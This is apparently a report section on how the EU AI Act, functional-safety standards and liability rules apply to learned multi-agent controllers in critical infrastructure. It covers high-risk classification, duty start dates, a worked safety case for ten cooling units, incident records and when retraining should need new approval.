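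### When a controller counts as high-risk

A controller can be high-risk under Annex III of the Act if it serves as a safety component in running road traffic, an electricity, gas, heating or water network, or digital infrastructure that counts as critical. It can also be high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift, and that product needs an outside assessment.

Under the amended definition, a component is a safety component if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. The amendment excludes systems used only for non-safety aspects of tasks such as performance optimisation, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. A policy that only saves energy in a heating network could still be high-risk, depending on what would protect people if it failed.

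The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page lists an AI system that adjusts traffic lights as in scope and one that only analyses traffic as out of scope. Speed-limit signs like Nashville's seem closer to the traffic lights. For data centres, the Commission includes a fire-alarm controller and excludes network optimisation, but does not mention cooling. A system that forecasts electricity demand is out of scope because the core safety functions are handled separately.

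According to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), the law firm McCann FitzGerald's summary of the Commission's draft guidelines, the Annex III category applies only if the authorities have designated the operator a "critical entity" under a separate directive. The legal duties for two identical pump controllers could therefore differ depending on who operates them.

The examples do not settle every case. The European Commission lists detecting anomalies in electricity-grid data as in scope when it supports decisions about critical functions, but also as out of scope when a human operator checks the results. Yet under the Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), human involvement does not affect whether a use falls within Annex III.

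The draft also predates the July amendment. It follows an older explanation in the Act's preamble, which DATUREX's *Recital 55* reproduces. That explanation describes a safety component as one that directly protects the infrastructure but is not necessary for it to function. This would seem to exclude a controller that a plant cannot run without, but the amended definition could include it because its failure is dangerous. Operators of such controllers should not rely on the older wording.

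Under the European Commission's draft, systems that coordinate through linked actions count as one system if together they serve a high-risk purpose, so dividing control among agents does not avoid the rules. Ten heating controllers trained on one log would probably count as one system. It is less clear how the rule applies to controllers supplied separately by different companies that interact only through the same pipes.

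### When the duties begin

| Controller | Start of the high-risk duties |
|---|---|
| Safety component in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or water, gas, heating or electricity supply | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety component of a regulated product that needs an outside assessment, such as a lift | 2 August 2028 |
| Safety component of machinery, such as a warehouse robot | By 2 August 2028, through the Machinery Regulation |
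| High-risk system already in service on the relevant date | Only after a significant change in its design |
| High-risk system intended for public authorities, even if already in service | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

Machinery has its own row because the European Union removed it from the Act's direct scope to avoid overlapping rules. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation. EUROGIP, a French occupational risk body, notes that harmonised standards for AI under that regulation are not yet available, although the regulation's essential safety requirements apply in full.

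### What the duties mean for a policy trained on logs

The Act divides most duties between the provider, which develops a system and sells it or puts it into service under its own name, and the deployer, which uses the system. An operator that trains a policy on its own logs and installs it is both provider and deployer.

The provider's data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. Since the new policy will run the plant differently, the provider should judge the log by how well it covers the situations that policy will bring about, not by how well it represents past operation. The documentation should name the behaviour policy, list important joint actions that the log lacks, and describe what has changed since the log was recorded.

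Risk management must continue throughout the system's life and cover hazards that arise from the agents' combined actions. A separate list of hazards for each agent would omit an overload that occurs only when three cooling units run on high together.

People can realistically supervise a system as a whole, but they cannot approve its every action. The Nashville system, for example, makes a decision for each of its 67 signs every 30 seconds, or 8,040 decisions an hour. Supervision is possible only if people understand the system's limits, can see when it is outside them, and can stop it.

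The Act also requires robustness against faults and attacks, including data poisoning. For systems that keep learning, it requires control of feedback loops, in which a policy's outputs become its later training data. A guarded plant has such a loop if engineers retrain the policy on the plant's logs and treat the policy's proposals as the actions carried out.

High-risk systems must record events automatically, and providers must report serious incidents. These include death, serious harm to health, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, according to the law firm Freshfields. The law firm Latham & Watkins gives the general deadline as 15 days after the company becomes aware of the incident, or 10 days if it may have caused a death. Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* gives a limit of two days for disruption of critical infrastructure.

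Many infrastructure companies will have a narrower reporting duty under the AI Act. If a provider of an Annex III system already has equivalent reporting duties under other EU law, the Act requires it to report only violations of fundamental rights, according to the text in activeMind.legal's *Article 73*. Other incidents go through the sector's own channels, so reports about similar controllers may end up with different authorities. Near misses may not be reported at all. If a guard stops an overload, nothing irreversible happens, but another operator of the same policy would want to know about it.

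### What functional-safety standards ask of machine learning

Functional safety engineering deals with equipment that must work correctly to prevent harm, such as an automatic shutdown. Its basic international standard, IEC 61508, grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. For a function in frequent or continuous use, SIL 1 allows fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, and each higher level is ten times stricter.

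A trial cannot establish such a rate for a learned policy. Supporting SIL 1 with 95% confidence would take 300,000 hours, or about 34 years, without a dangerous failure, by the earlier formula 3/T. The standard therefore also relies on disciplined design, in which engineers trace each requirement to the code that implements it and to a test. They cannot trace requirements to the weights of a neural network in this way. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 mentions artificial intelligence only as a way to correct faults, and advises against that use at SIL 2 and above.

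ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, discusses machine learning in more detail but sets no binding requirements. It classifies AI by how far existing safety standards can cover it and by how it is used. Uses range from making decisions within a safety function to having no influence on any safety function because engineers have separated the two. An offline-trained policy is much easier to justify when it is separated in this way.

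ISO 3691-4, the safety standard for driverless warehouse trucks, requires the functions that detect people to meet a specified level of reliability. A laser scanner can stop the truck whatever its navigation software commands, so the argument that people are protected does not depend on how well the software learned to drive.

How reliable a guard must be depends on how often the policy it protects against could fail. Suppose a plant may have a dangerous event at most once in 1,000 years. Under IEC 61508, engineers may not assume that an ordinary control system fails dangerously less than once per 100,000 hours unless they treat it as safety equipment. At that rate, the guard would have to act about once every 11 years and could miss one occasion in 88. If the only evidence for a learned policy is a clean 2,000-hour trial, the earlier bound of 13 violations a year applies, and the guard could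 miss only about one in 13,000.

A guard's independence matters as much as its reliability. Suppose 5% of dangerous actions result from a faulty temperature sensor that the guard also uses, and the guard misses all of these but only 1% of the rest. It then misses 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01, or about 6%, of dangerous actions. A separate sensor costs far less than making the policy six times safer. A guard trained on the policy's own log is a poor choice because it may share the policy's errors, and because its protective purpose would make the guard itself a safety component.

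The US cybersecurity agency CISA, its Australian counterpart and agencies from several other countries give similar advice in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). They advise operators of systems that run physical equipment to consider whether they need AI for the task, keep people in charge of safety, and make sure that the AI can fail without disrupting critical operations. Security also determines whether a guard is independent in practice, because an intruder can disable both the policy and its guard if they run on one computer.

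### A safety case for ten cooling units

A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in particular conditions. A safety case for a team of controllers trained on logged data might cover ten cooling units that share an 80-kilowatt supply and must keep a server hall below 27°C.

The claim would be that the hall stays below 27°C and the units draw no more than 80 kilowatts, whatever the learned policies command. Covering every possible command makes the claim provable, because engineers can test the guards against the worst commands without predicting what the policies will do.

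The operating conditions might require at least nine working units, a server load within a set maximum, and outdoor temperatures no higher than those at which engineers have tested the fallback controller. If nine units are limited to 8 kilowatts each, their combined 72 kilowatts must be enough to remove the heat.

Because the hardware limits each unit to 8 kilowatts, engineers can verify the power claim by arithmetic, but they need measurements to verify the temperature claim. Suppose the hall warms by at most 0.3°C a minute when the policies stop all cooling, and the fallback controller takes five minutes to halt the rise. The hall would then warm by up to 1.5°C. With another 0.5°C allowed for sensor error, an independent thermostat must hand control to the fallback controller at 25°C or below. Engineers can test this by setting every fan to its lowest speed, first in a simulator and then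 in the hall with the servers lightly loaded.

Off-policy estimates, benchmark scores and the guarantees of conservative training would support a separate claim about energy savings, and a reviewer should object if they are used to support the safety claim. Results from the staged handover contribute to both claims, since they show how much energy the policies save and how often the guards have to act.

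Some hazards would remain:

- A hot spot could form between the thermostats.
- A technician could raise a power limit during a repair and forget to restore it.
- Frequent handovers could wear out valves or tempt staff to switch off the alarm.

The case should name these hazards and give each one an owner. It should also state when the operator will withdraw the policies, for example after two thermostat handovers in a month, after guards change more than 1% of actions in a week, or as soon as any operating condition no longer holds. The person on duty should be able to withdraw them without asking permission.

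### Who answers for a joint failure

In the earlier example, two pumps overloaded their shared supply by ramping up at the same time, even though both guards worked according to their rules. Several people had made decisions that allowed the overload.

The data owner knew how the logs were recorded, but may not have mentioned that a central controller used to keep the pumps from rising together. The developer chose a training method that assumed this would continue. The integrator, who connected the controllers to the plant, gave each pump its own guard but assigned no one to check the total. The operator may have seen the pumps rise together during the trial and continued anyway. The integrator has the strongest responsibility for the shared limit because it is the first to see the finished combination, but it can only manage the hazards that the others disclose.

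Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers must agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. If another company changes a system so much that it becomes the new provider, the original provider must pass on documentation and known failure modes, unless it had clearly specified that the system was not to be made high-risk. The European Union's amendment to the Act allows fines for breaching these duties. The Act lists suppliers of models, tools, services and components but does not mention data, so a developer who buys logs should make the necessary disclosures a term of the contract.

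The EU's revised Product Liability Directive sets rules for compensation and treats software as a product. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them, and the companies then settle the shares among themselves. Someone injured by the overload would therefore not need to work out which controller was to blame. The directive does not cover damage to property used only for business, so a data centre's claim for burnt-out servers would depend mainly on its contracts and national law.

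### Records that can explain a joint failure

An investigator has to reconstruct what each agent knew when it acted. For every agent and step, the record should therefore contain:

- the observations and messages as the agent received them, with the times of sending and arrival;
- the action the policy proposed, any change by a guard, and the action the equipment carried out;
- the versions of the policy, the guard and their settings;
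- any human override, and the state of shared resources such as the power supply.

All the clocks must agree closely. If two pumps ramp up one second apart and their clocks differ by three seconds, the record may show them in the wrong order. The database should also preserve the delays in late messages rather than correct them.

These records allow engineers to replay the failure in a simulator and change one action at a time. In the example of two pumps, keeping either at 40 kilowatts would have prevented the overload. With three pumps, this test can fail. Suppose they share a limit of 145 kilowatts and all rise from 40 to 60, for a total of 180. Holding back any one pump still leaves the total over the limit at 160, but holding back two reduces it to 140. Investigators therefore need to test combinations of actions. Ten agents have 1,024 combinations of "acted" and "held back", which a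 simulator can run through, but 67 agents have more than 10²⁰, so investigators would have to start with neighbours or with agents that share equipment.

Storage is a smaller problem. At one kilobyte per decision, the 67 signs would produce about 190 megabytes a day. The AI Act requires companies to keep the automatic logs for at least six months. That minimum is too short for a plant whose operation changes with the seasons, because someone investigating a failure in July would want to see the logs from the previous July.

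### Why retraining should need new approval

Retraining can change a policy's behaviour everywhere, even in situations the new data does not cover. In a multi-agent system, retraining one agent also changes the conditions for the others. If engineers retrain one of two carts and it now tends to keep right, the unchanged cart becomes unsafe too. Approval should therefore apply to a named set of policy versions that engineers have tested together.

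A new approval after retraining need not repeat every step of the first. If the safety claim holds whatever the policies command, the proof of the power limit still applies. But retraining may change how often the guards have to act, so the operator should still repeat the staged handover, much as the Nashville team retested each software release.

Under the AI Act, a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, but changes that the provider planned and documented in advance do not count as substantial. A provider could therefore define a permitted range for routine retraining, which is reasonable if the range limits the policies' behaviour as well as the training procedure. Daily retraining, as in the DeepMind and Trane buildings, would need automatic tests and strict limits, since nobody can prepare a full safety case every day.

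The exemption for older systems gives operators a reason not to retrain them. A system already in service stays outside the high-risk duties until its design changes significantly, and the European Union does not specify whether new weights in the same network are such a change. An operator might keep an outdated policy rather than risk losing the exemption, even when a dirty heat exchanger or new servers have made retraining necessary. The Commission could reduce this incentive by explaining which kinds of retraining count as significant changes.

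### Is existing safety engineering enough?

Some engineers would treat a learned policy like any other unreliable component. They argue that safety engineering already handles human error, faulty software and worn valves by placing trusted protection around them, and that a circuit breaker works the same way whatever caused the bad command. Special rules for learned policies would, in their view, add paperwork without improving that protection. The European Union partly accepted the concern about duplicate rules when it moved machinery to its own regulation.

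Others argue that learning introduces faults that conventional reviews do not check for. A conventional review would check whether a temperature sensor is accurate, but not normally whether the log is varied enough to train a controller or whether a guard's corrections push the policy into unfamiliar states. The European Union names unpredictable behaviour and poor robustness among the risks specific to AI, and requires the machinery rules to reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

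There are almost no rules specific to multi-agent systems. The amendment lists categories of AI technology that outside assessors must be qualified to examine. These include systems that process structured data, systems that learn from their environment, and "agentic AI", but no category covers teams of controllers. An assessor could therefore be qualified to examine a team trained on logged data without ever having tested a joint action.

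The first view is convincing for the cooling hall, where a few simple devices can enforce every important limit. It is weaker for air taxis or dense traffic, where stopping may be dangerous and whether one agent's action is safe depends on what the others do. The guard must then solve much of the same coordination problem as the policies, so engineers cannot keep it simple. Both cases would benefit from a modest rule that whoever approves a team of controllers must see evidence from tests of the whole team, including with a missing member, a late message and an agent running an older version.
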